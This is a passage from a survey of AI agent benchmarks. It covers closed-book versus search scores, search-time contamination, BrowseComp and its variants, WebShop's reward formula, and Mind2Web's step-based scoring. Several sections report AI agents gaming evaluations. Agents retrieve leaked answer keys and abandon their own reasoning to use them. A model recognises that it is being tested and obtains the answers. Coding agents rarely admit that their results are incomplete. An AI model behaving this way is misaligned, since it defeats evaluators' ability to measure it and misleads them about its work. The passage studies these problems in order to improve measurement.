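A closed-book score does set limits on what search contributed. Let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly without tools, $s$ the share it answers correctly with them, and $g$ the share it gets right only with tools. Then

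$$\max(0,\, s - c) \;\le\; g \;\le\; \min(s,\, 1 - c)$$

For PaLM on HotPotQA, $s$ was 27.4% with ReAct and $c$ was 28.7%, so $g$ lies between 0 and 27.4%. These scores are possible if searching was useless, and also if all of ReAct's correct answers depended on it. Researchers can narrow the range by comparing the two verdicts on each question.

Questions about old Wikipedia facts are a poor test of whether an agent looked up its answer or remembered it. HotPotQA's paragraphs date from October 2017, and language models routinely train on Wikipedia, so a current model has very probably seen the evidence for every question. If the fact has not changed, remembering it and looking it up produce the same answer. If it has changed, the stored answer is out of date, so the scoring favours an agent that remembers the old fact over one that looks up the current one. This happened in the ReAct experiments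 with the hotel that had grown since the question was written.

An agent's search record is limited evidence that it found the answer by searching. A model that can already guess the answer can search for it by name, find a passage that confirms it, and leave a trajectory that looks like research. Liu and colleagues check whether a retrieved passage contained the reference answer, so their method would count this as a grounded success.

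### Finding the answer key

An agent with access to the open web can also find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) defines the term in its title as an agent's retrieval of clues to an answer that derive from the test set. This happens while the agent is working on the question, whereas ordinary contamination happens during training. Under this definition, an agent can legitimately use a Wikipedia article that answers a HotPotQA question, but not a web page that reproduces the question with its answer.

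Han and colleagues ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions; SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They searched the agents' logs for copies of these benchmarks from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents had retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA and 2–4% of GPQA. In some logs, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

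On HLE, Perplexity's Deep Research agent was over 20 points more accurate on the contaminated questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since only about 3% of the questions were affected, contamination changes a total score by at most about half a point. That matters only when two systems have very close scores, as the leaders on HLE often do.

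When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below normal, which suggests that answers also leak on sites other than Hugging Face. But date limits let some answers through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested date filters on forecasting questions, where later pages contain the outcome. At least one retrieved page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

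Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of leakage. An agent may see links to a benchmark in its search results, open a page with the question's text or source but no answer, or open a page with both question and answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions and used another language model to judge whether a page revealed the answer.

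| Benchmark | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | Gain (points) | Questions with the answer retrieved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 14.9 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0 | 94.9 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| HLE, medical subset | 15.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 12.2 | 0.9 |

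*Tongyi Deep Research, from Wang and colleagues. The last two columns are calculations from their results.*

In the first four rows, leaked answers are common enough to explain the whole gain from searching, but they may explain less of it, because the agent may have known some of those answers anyway. In the last two rows, leaks are too rare to explain the whole gain. On MedXpertQA, they could account for at most about one point of a 12-point gain, so most of that gain came from something else, presumably useful medical sources. The judge missed about one leak in six when the researchers checked it against human labels on one of the sets, which doesn't change these conclusions.

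Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on the HLE subset. This is the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious links appeared. The gap may exist because those 77 questions were harder. The agent retrieved the actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised its score by two points at most.

Seeing the answer online also matters less for a model that can answer without searching. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without.

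Neither study covered HotPotQA or FEVER. The ReAct agent could open only Wikipedia articles, which practically rules out this problem, but a current agent with an ordinary search engine could find HotPotQA's development questions along with their answers. For agents that operate websites, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recommends cutting self-hosted sites off from outside pages. For the live web, where looking things up is part of the skill being tested, it recommends dated tasks and answers.

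### Hard to find, easy to check

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI designed BrowseComp's questions to require searching. Question writers started from a fact and worked backwards, listing several properties of the answer. Each property fits many other things, but together they identify only the answer. One question asks for a paper from a particular language-technology conference, published between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Finding it might mean looking up where the authors studied for thousands of papers, but checking a proposed answer takes a few searches.

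The writers checked that the OpenAI models available to them could not answer the question, and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five simple searches. They also aimed for questions that another person could not solve within ten minutes. The finished benchmark has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to score. A writer who works backwards from an answer knows that it fits the clues but can't be sure that no other answer does.

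People find the questions very hard. Wei and colleagues gave 1,255 of them to the same pool of people who wrote the questions. No one worked on their own questions or had AI help, and they could give up after two hours. They gave answers to 29.2% of the questions, and 86.4% of those answers matched the reference, which is about a quarter of all the questions.

In 2025, GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions, or 1.9% with browsing, and OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered 51.5%. The scores reported in September 2026 are far higher:

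| Model | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |

*Best score at any effort setting, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.*

Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, lists a BrowseComp score of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it coordinates four agents in parallel. BrowseComp no longer separates the best systems very well, and they score much higher on it than people who spend two hours on a question.

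BrowseComp's design guards fairly well against shortcuts in the questions, since one clue rarely identifies the answer and the writers discarded questions that models could easily solve. It guards much less well against models answering from memory. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 answered 9.9% of the questions without browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that six more recent models answered between 20.4% and 44.5% of BrowseComp in closed-book tests, where each model had four attempts at a question and needed only one to be correct.

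Four attempts make lucky guesses more likely, but the comparison with search is fair because the models had four attempts there too. Models with similar scores can rely on search to very different degrees. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% without tools to 69.8% with them, so by the inequality above it needed its tools for at least 49.4% of the questions. MiniMax M2.5 went from 44.5% to 73.0%, so it needed them for at least 28.5%.

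Answers to BrowseComp questions have leaked onto the web, and the benchmark has no defence against this. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and obtained its answers. The measured effect on the score is small. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, a better detector found three more "unintended solutions", and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic reported a similar correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which nine such cases lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

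Anthropic also ran teams of agents on the same questions. The detector flagged 11 of the Opus team's answers. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the team still got 8 right. The Sonnet team still got 5 of its 11 right. An agent that finds a leaked answer may therefore have been able to answer the question without it, so subtracting every contaminated success would overcorrect.

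### A closed library

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), keeps 830 of BrowseComp's questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, the collection includes documents that people have confirmed support the answer and others that look relevant but don't help. Every agent searches the same documents, so results are repeatable, and an agent can't find a page that lists the benchmark's answers.

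The fixed collection also lets researchers change the search engine and hold everything else constant. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer engine that matches by meaning. But these scores don't fully measure how well an agent would handle the real web, because the evidence is certain to be in the collection, among 100,000 documents instead of billions.

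The fixed collection prevents search-time contamination, but the questions are still BrowseComp's, so a model that remembers an answer can still give it. The collection also makes it possible to study memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports an experiment that removed every supporting document from the collection and left the search tool running. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, so the agents often failed to fall back on what they knew.

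*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and search without direction when they find no confirmation. Consistent with this, more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

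The evidence suggests, but doesn't show, that the agents weren't really searching. Thinking of a likely candidate and then checking it is a sensible way to approach a BrowseComp question, and a skilled human researcher would do the same. The collapse after the evidence was removed also has a less damning explanation. The remaining documents included some chosen because they are misleading, so an agent that trusts its sources over its memory would do badly in this test but well in normal use. The experiment does establish that these agents give up correct answers too readily when a search turns up nothing.

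### Facts too new to remember

The most direct way to keep a model from answering from memory is to ask about things that happened after its training. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from regularly updated sources, such as databases of films, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The designers left out facts that were likely to change and widely reported events, which a model might have picked up in later training. Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question if they found any.

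Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With tools, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp under the same conditions. The drop ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0. These BrowseComp scores are lower than those the developers reported, partly because every model used the same plain scaffold, without aids for long searches.

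New questions could also be harder. To check this, the designers gave both benchmarks to people who had not helped write them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard to search for and that memory accounts for much of the difference in the models' scores. The comparison is less conclusive about rankings. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth, but the same three models, Seed 2.0, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, led on both benchmarks.

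This protection is temporary because a model trained a year later may know the facts. The questions therefore need regular replacement, which makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Using recent facts also doesn't prevent leaks, because anyone can publish the new questions and their answers on the web, as happened with the old ones.

A benchmark can also set a task that a lucky guess can't complete. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) asks agents to find every relevant item in a fixed collection, so a remembered answer helps little. It uses ten collections in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%, far below the scores above 90% on BrowseComp. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of the collection.

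## What does the WebShop score reward?

To complete a WebShop task, an agent has to find a product in a simulated shop, select the right size or colour, and buy it. A formula then grades the purchase and gives partial credit, so researchers report both an average score and a success rate. Agents sometimes rank differently on the two measures.

### The shop

Yao and colleagues took the shop's 1.18 million products from Amazon's fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food sections. To write each of the 12,087 instructions, a crowd worker looked at one product, with its category and buying options, and described it as if to a clever shopping assistant. Workers were not supposed to copy the product's full title. The instructions average 16 words.

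The site has four types of page: a search page, a results page, an item page with options such as size and colour, and an item-detail page with further information. An agent can only enter a query on the search page or choose a button on the other pages, for example to open a product, select an option or go back. Choosing "Buy" ends the attempt.

The search engine ranks products with BM25, a standard formula for keyword matching, and shows the top 50 on five pages of results. Wording matters because a search for the full text of an instruction misses the intended product more than half of the time. One shopper looking for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, didn't find them with a long query. Product listings tend to abbreviate "inches", "width" and "height", so the shopper tried "66 x 66 blackout shades" and found them.

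### Attributes the agent never sees

Grading purchases automatically requires a record of which products are waterproof, easy to install or good for dry skin. Yao and colleagues collected two-word phrases from the product texts and ranked them within each category by TF-IDF, a statistic that favours phrases common in one text but rare in others. They read the top 200 phrases for each category and removed those that made no sense ("oz ml") or were too vague ("hair color"). This left 670 attributes in total, with each product having about three.

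The workers who wrote the instructions saw these attributes and ticked the ones they had included, so the grading program has a checklist for every task. The agent sees neither the checklist nor the products' attribute labels, and must judge from the instruction and the product page whether an item is suitable.

*ShopSimulator* (2026), a shopping benchmark that follows WebShop's reward code, describes how the code matches attributes. The code first looks for each required attribute in the product's attribute list, allowing for small differences in spelling. If that fails, it looks in the title and description. A product can therefore earn credit for an attribute that the TF-IDF procedure missed, but a synonym usually earns nothing.

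### Grading a pair of sneakers

The reward for buying a product is

$$r = T \times \frac{a + o + b}{A + O + 1}$$

where $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction requires, and $a$ and $o$ are how many of them the purchase has. The term $b$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and $T$ depends on the type of product. The fraction is thus the share of requirements that the purchase meets, with every requirement counting equally.

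The type factor $T$ lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of thing. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two, but a shopper who wants one will not accept the other. The program compares the nouns in the product's title with those in the intended product's title, and also compares the two products' categories. If the titles have no nouns in common, the factor is 0 and so is the whole reward. If they have very few, the factor is 0.1. A doubtful match gets 0.5 and a good one gets 1. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix gives 0.5 to products that match on every count and 1 to some weaker matches, which is presumably a slip.)

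In the paper's example, a shopper wants black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The checklist has two attributes, "waterproof" and "soft sole", one colour option and the price limit, so the denominator is 4.

| Purchase | Requirements met | Type factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right shoe in black and blue | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The right shoe, with no colour selected | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
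| A similar shoe that meets every requirement except the price limit | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| An item that meets all four requirements, but whose title has almost no nouns in common with the target's | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

Only the first of these counts as a success. The agent doesn't have to buy the exact product the crowd worker saw, since many shirts can satisfy a request for a red shirt.

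*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) shows how an actual purchase was graded. The product was of the right type and within the price limit, but it had only half of the required attributes and none of the options, so it received a reward of 0.4. These numbers fit a checklist with two attributes and two options, which gives $(1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4$.

### When the score and the success rate disagree

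The task score is the average reward multiplied by 100, whereas the success rate counts only rewards of exactly 1. If $S$ is the average reward, $p$ the success rate and $f$ the average reward of the failed attempts, then

$$S = p + (1 - p)f$$

so a higher score can come from more successes or from better failures. The last column of this table is a calculation from the results that Yao and colleagues report for the 500 test instructions.

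| Shopper | Score | Success rate (%) | Average reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: search for the instruction, buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6 | 0.40 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1 | 0.43 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 | 0.47 |
| Crowd workers, average | 75.5 | 50.0 | 0.51 |
| Crowd workers, experts | 82.1 | 59.6 | 0.56 |

The rule never opens a second product or selects an option, but it still gets almost half the maximum score because the first result is often the right kind of item at an acceptable price and usually has some of the required attributes. The low success rate better describes the rule's performance on the shopping task.

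WebShop's imitation-learning agent used one language model to write queries and another to choose buttons, both trained on 1,012 human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trained the button-choosing model further on the reward. The score rose by 2.5 points, while the success rate fell by 0.4 percentage points, a drop too small to be meaningful on 500 tasks. All of the improvement in score came from more partial credit on failed tasks.

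The agent also took fewer steps per attempt than before, down from an average of 9.4 to fewer than five, and looked at fewer products. It did better on attributes, type and price, but its average score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. The reward may have encouraged this, because an agent that buys the right sneakers without choosing a colour still gets three-quarters of the points, even though a person who received the wrong colour would probably return them.

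Partial credit is still useful for weak agents because they rarely succeed fully. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took failed attempts by small models and tested which single change of action would have helped most. They used the reward as their main measure on WebShop, and the differences they found were smaller when they counted only full successes.

### Is it harder to search or to choose?

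Yao and colleagues tested this with an oracle, a program with access to the hidden reward. It takes a search query, opens every result, tries every combination of options, and buys the product and options with the highest reward.

| Query given to the oracle | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Text of the instruction | 85.4 |
| Query written by the imitation-learning model | 84.2 |
| Expert's first query | 85.6 |
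| Expert's last query | 87.8 |

With the same query, the oracle succeeds on 85.4% of the tasks and the rule on 9.6%. The best and worst queries differ by only 3.6 points. The researchers conclude that choosing the right actions is a major bottleneck, but that a good query still helps.

The oracle earned full marks in 85.4% of tasks, even though a search for the instruction's text misses the intended product more than half of the time. It must therefore have earned full marks with a different product in roughly a third of the tasks or more. This can happen because the shop is large enough that several items often meet the same requirements.

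But the experiment makes choosing a product look easier than it is. The oracle knows the hidden attributes and takes hundreds or thousands of steps per task, whereas the experts took about 11. It would also buy an unsuitable product that the reward wrongly accepts. The result shows that a simple query usually brings up a good enough product, but it doesn't show that a shopper could recognise it. Ordinary agents look at only a few results, so they benefit more from having a good product near the top. The imitation-learning agent's success rate dropped by about three points when it searched for the instruction text instead of writing its own query, whereas the oracle did slightly better with the instruction text.

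### Why do experts fail four tasks in ten?

The experts were the best seven of 13 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. Some of their failures were due to errors in the automatic reward. Yao and colleagues regraded 100 expert attempts by hand, using the same formula but accepting synonyms, so that a product described as "easy carry" could count as lightweight. The experts' average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. For 100 attempts by average workers, it rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. The manual score was never lower than the automatic one, so the automatic reward errs by scoring too low, and in this sample it underestimated the experts' scores more than the average workers'.

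The researchers published the new scores but no new success rate, so we don't know how many of the experts' failures were really successes. At least a tenth of the regraded purchases must still have fallen short of full marks, because the average was only 89.9.

Some of these failures probably came from impatience. Workers earned 70 cents per attempt, and the weaker ones often searched once and bought the first promising item even if it lacked the right options. Individual workers completed between 10% and 69.5% of the tasks. Searching was a smaller problem, because the oracle could have completed 87.8% of the tasks using the experts' last queries.

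The rules also differ from ordinary shopping. Workers were told not to rely on product photographs, because the reward depends only on text. Socks that are obviously blue in the picture don't count as blue unless the text on the page describes them that way. Workers were also advised to look for options that match the instruction almost word for word.

A careful shopper could therefore score higher than the experts' 59.6%. An agent that beats that figure may have searched for longer, or may have learned in training which wording the reward accepts. In *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan designed a new reward that recognises synonyms, which raised the experts' automatic score from 81.5 to 87.7 and closed about three-quarters of the gap to the manual score.

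### From the simulated shop to Amazon and eBay

Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 of the test instructions, without further training. A program converted each real page into WebShop's plain format and turned the agents' choices back into web addresses. The agents searched and browsed the real sites, but the program simulated choosing options and buying the product. The researchers scored the results by hand.

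| Shopper | Amazon: score | Amazon: success (%) | eBay: score | eBay: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 45.8 | 19 | 31.7 | 7 |
| Imitation learning | 61.5 | 27 | 58.2 | 21 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 65.9 | 25 | 62.3 | 21 |
| Crowd workers | 88.2 | 65 | 79.7 | 40 |

The two trained agents did about as well on Amazon as in the simulation, which is encouraging. But with 100 tasks, a success rate near 25% has a standard error of more than four points, so their lead over the rule on Amazon could be chance. The rule succeeded twice as often on Amazon as in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. The agents' 14-point lead on eBay is more convincing, and eBay is the harder test of whether the skill transfers because WebShop's products come from Amazon. Both tests avoided logins, payments and anything else missing from the converted pages. Later tests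 on live websites had to handle these.

### A training ground in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use WebShop mainly to train agents by reinforcement learning and to compare training methods. Like HotPotQA, it suits both uses because a program can grade every attempt.

The usual reference point is GiGPO, from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). An earlier method, GRPO, gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on the attempt's outcome. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same page in different attempts, which works in WebShop because attempts at the same task often pass through identical pages.

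*Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where GiGPO assigns misleading credit. The task requires the colour Zest and the size 5X, and the agent has already chosen Zest. In one attempt it pointlessly clicks Zest again and goes on to succeed. In another it sensibly selects 5X but makes a mistake later. GiGPO gives more credit to the pointless click because that attempt succeeded. The paper's method also uses the outcomes of other attempts that reached the same point by the same action, so it favours selecting 5X.

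*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent a few actions from the end of a successful attempt and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. The training reward is 1 for full success and 0 for anything else, so the agent gains nothing from a nearly right purchase.

| Agent | Score | Success rate (%) | Average reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 31.8 | 23.7 | 0.11 |
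| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.5 | 35.9 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ReAct prompting | 40.1 | 11.3 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 86.2 | 75.2 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen and colleagues | 90.2 | 79.7 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Du and colleagues | 88.6 | 80.2 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Du and colleagues | 92.5 | 82.6 | 0.57 |

*The first three rows are comparison figures from Du and colleagues. The last column is a calculation.*

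GPT-4o has a lower score than the tiny Qwen model with ReAct prompting, but succeeds twice as often. Its failed attempts score almost nothing, which suggests that many of them ended without a purchase. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the table doesn't show that small trained models shop better than current large ones.

Score and success rate can also rank trained agents differently. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the new method has the highest success rate, 71.5% against 67.6% for GiGPO, but GiGPO has a slightly higher score.

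Agents still often fail by choosing the wrong options. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026), which improves an agent's written instructions instead of training the model, sorts 62 failed attempts by cause. In half of them, the agent bought broadly the right product in the wrong size, colour or quantity. In another 27%, it ran out of steps. In one attempt, the agent kept trying to buy from a page where that action was invalid until it had used all 15 steps. After a rule for such cases was added, it went back a page and completed the same purchase with a full score. In *HarnessX* (2026), changes to the software around the model reduced repetitive searching, and most of the remaining failures were misjudgments about products. Missed details such as size or sleeve length made up 17% of the failures.

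Published WebShop results don't all come from the same version of the shop. The code released by Yao and colleagues loads only 1,000 products by default, and Chen and colleagues use this small shop with program-generated instructions. Each search returns up to 50 products, which is a twentieth of the small shop's catalogue.

Even the same method gets different results across papers. For GiGPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original success rate was 65.0%, a later rerun got 67.6%, and Chen and colleagues list 73.8%. *MileGPO* (2026), which allows 30 steps instead of the usual 15, lists a run at 76.2%. This 11-point spread is larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. Du and colleagues average results from three samples of 128 randomly chosen tasks, but they test the same trained model each time, so their margin of error doesn't include the variation between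 training runs.

Some of these results cannot be compared with the human baseline. The experts reached 59.6% in the full shop with instructions written by people, so the 79.7% that Chen and colleagues report in a shop with 1,000 products does not show that their agent shops better than the experts.

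## What does Mind2Web measure by comparing an agent with a recorded demonstration?

Mind2Web grades each step of a task by comparing the action an agent predicts on a saved page with the action a person took there. WebShop's reward, in contrast, depends only on what the agent buys.

### How people recorded the tasks

Deng and colleagues first divided travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information into 31 narrower domains, then picked three to five popular American websites for each.

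Crowd workers then proposed tasks for these sites, describing a goal rather than the steps towards it. The researchers showed them sample tasks from ChatGPT for ideas, but rejected proposals that were too similar to the samples.

Next, the workers demonstrated their own tasks in a browser. They practised first and closed any pop-ups so the recordings would contain only useful actions. When a worker clicked on part of a page, the recording tool held back the click, prompted the worker to say what they wanted to do, and then did it. For actions that would have affected other people, such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, the tool offered a fake click, which it recorded but did not carry out.

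Mind2Web's researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations and discarded 61. They removed unnecessary steps from 187 of the remaining 2,350 and revised 390 task descriptions to better match the recorded actions. The average task has 7.3 actions.

The training set has 1,009 tasks. The others form three test sets, which differ in how unfamiliar they are to a model trained on that set:

| Test set | Tasks | What is new |
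|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | the task, but not the website |
| Cross-website | 177 | the website, but not the general area |
| Cross-domain | 912 | the whole area (information or services) |

### Scoring a search for a minivan

One task is to find a minivan in "Brooklyn City" from April 5 to April 8 for a 22-year-old renter. In the recording, the worker types "Brooklyn" into the location box, chooses "Brooklyn, NY, US" from the suggestions, then clicks the pick-up date.

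Element accuracy is the share of steps where the agent selects the recorded element or one that the scoring program treats as equivalent. Operation F1 measures how many words the agent's operation shares with the recorded one, including any text to be typed. A step succeeds only if both the element and the operation are completely right. If $s_t$ is 1 when step $t$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, a task with $n$ recorded steps gets

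$$\text{step success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t, \qquad \text{task success} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

The published figures are averages of these over all tasks. Here is how the rules would grade four possible first actions in the minivan task:

| Agent's first action | Right element? | Operation F1 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type "Brooklyn" in the location box | yes | 1 | success |
| Type "Brooklyn City" in the location box | yes | 0.8 | failure |
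| Click on the location box, to type in it next | yes | 0 | failure |
| Click on the pick-up date | no | 0 | failure |

Any of these could be the start of a successful search.

Whatever the agent predicts, the next step starts from the recorded page, with the recorded actions listed as its history. If the agent clicked on the date first, it would still see "Brooklyn" typed in at step two. It never has to notice or undo its own mistakes, and the history gives it hints about the worker's route. It also doesn't have to decide when the task is finished, because the recording has a fixed number of steps.

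### From single steps to whole tasks

In 2023, Deng and colleagues built an agent called MindAct. A small language model ranks the elements on the page and keeps the top 50, and a larger model chooses among them in a series of multiple-choice questions. On about 11% of steps in the cross-task set, the top 50 did not include the right element, so the larger model could not choose it.

With Flan-T5-XL, a Google model that the researchers trained on the demonstrations, MindAct got 52.0% of the cross-task steps right and completed 5.2% of the tasks. If every task had 7.3 steps and each step succeeded independently with a probability of 52%, the task success rate would be

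$$0.52^{7.3} \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8%. The reported rate is six times as high.

Supplying the correct history can't explain this difference. A task counts as complete only if every step is right, and in that case the agent's own history would match the recorded one. Supplying the history does affect the step success rate, because after an error the agent continues from the correct history instead of its own.

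A more likely explanation is that tasks differ in length and difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have four steps and half have ten. At 52% per step, the agent would complete 7.3% of the short tasks and 0.1% of the long ones, or 3.7% overall. If it instead gets 64% of steps right in half of the tasks of each length and 40% in the other half, the average per step is still 52%, but the task success rate rises to 5.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that fairly ordinary variation between tasks could account for the whole gap.

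The task success rate is also too coarse to rank agents this weak. A smaller version of Flan-T5 got fewer steps right (50.3%) than the larger one but completed more tasks (7.1%), 18 against 13.

### A different route counts as an error

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent fails if it takes a valid route that the worker did not record. Their scoring program fixes a small part of this problem by looking for page elements equivalent to the recorded one and accepting those too. For example, a button may contain a separate piece of text, and clicking on either does the same thing.

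This doesn't catch every case. In *ScribeAgent* (2024), Shen, Jain and colleagues trained a language model on recordings of people's everyday work on the web, but not on Mind2Web. The model got 51.2% of the cross-task steps right, nearly as many as Flan-T5-XL, but completed none of the 252 tasks. It often chose an element nested inside the recorded one, or another element with the same function. It also tended to click on a text box before typing in it, whereas Mind2Web's recordings go straight to the typing. The extra click is harmless on a real website, but in Mind2Web it can make the agent fail every task that involves typing.

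Shen and colleagues then relaxed the scoring for a version of the agent that picks its target directly from the page's HTML. They accepted nested elements and elements with the same type and text, and treated a click on a text box as typing. Task success rose from zero on all three test sets to between 5.7% and 11.8%. The new rules may be too generous, since a page of search results can have many identical "Add to cart" buttons, only one of them for the right product. They also don't help an agent that takes steps in a different order, such as entering a flight's date before its destination.

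Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, estimated how often this happens by sorting the errors of an agent that used Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Type of error | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2 |
| Different use or order of filters | 11.4 |
| Misunderstanding of the task or page | 21.5 |
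| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3 |
| Suspected mistake in the dataset | 7.6 |

About half of the errors were defensible actions. When the task was to buy Nike shoes, for instance, the agent clicked on the Nike brand page instead of the "Shoes" category. The sample covers a single model and is small, since the percentages fit a total of 79 errors. When the researchers accepted some steps in a different order, scores rose by up to 8.3%, but a route through the brand page still failed.

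A test on live websites suggests that the effect on whole tasks is much larger. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V describe its next action in words, and people identified the page element it meant. On saved pages, GPT-4V got 61.9% to 65.0% of steps right, depending on the test set. At that rate, an agent would match every step of the recording in only a small share of tasks. On live websites, GPT-4V completed 51.1% of tasks.

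Testing on saved pages also understated the difference between agents. On saved pages, GPT-4V led a trained Flan-T5 model by 8 to 24 points in step success, but on live sites it completed 51.1% of tasks and Flan-T5 completed 8.9%. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom had built Mind2Web, concluded that live tests measure real performance better. They stopped reporting task success on saved pages because the measure doesn't allow an agent to explore or to correct its errors.

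### Checkpoints in place of a path

A less drastic fix is to require only the parts of a route that every successful attempt should share. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built Mind2Web-Live by revising 542 of Mind2Web's tasks for use on live websites and marking 2,439 intermediate states that an agent has to reach, about 4.5 per task. A required state might be a particular web address or a selected element. For a flight search, it could be the results page for the right city and date, regardless of which the agent entered first.

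The task success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reaches all of the required states, while the completion rate includes partial credit for reaching some of them. The best agent Pan and colleagues tested achieved a task success rate of 23.1% and a completion rate of 48.8%. Unlike Mind2Web's step success rate, these figures come from runs in which the agent's mistakes carried over into later steps.

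But the required states depend on how someone expected the task to be done. An agent that finds the right shoes with the search bar could miss a state that requires a certain filter. The states can also stop working when a website changes its addresses or layout. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to distrust this kind of scoring. While preparing Online-Mind2Web, a later live benchmark, they checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated demonstrations.

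Live results also depend on where the test takes place. The project's code page, *WebCanvas* (2024), lists results for GPT-3.5 on the 104 test tasks, all run on Windows with Chrome. The model completed 16.5% of the tasks from the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. Chance could explain some of the differences with so few tasks, but websites also show different pages to visitors from different countries and may block some visitors.

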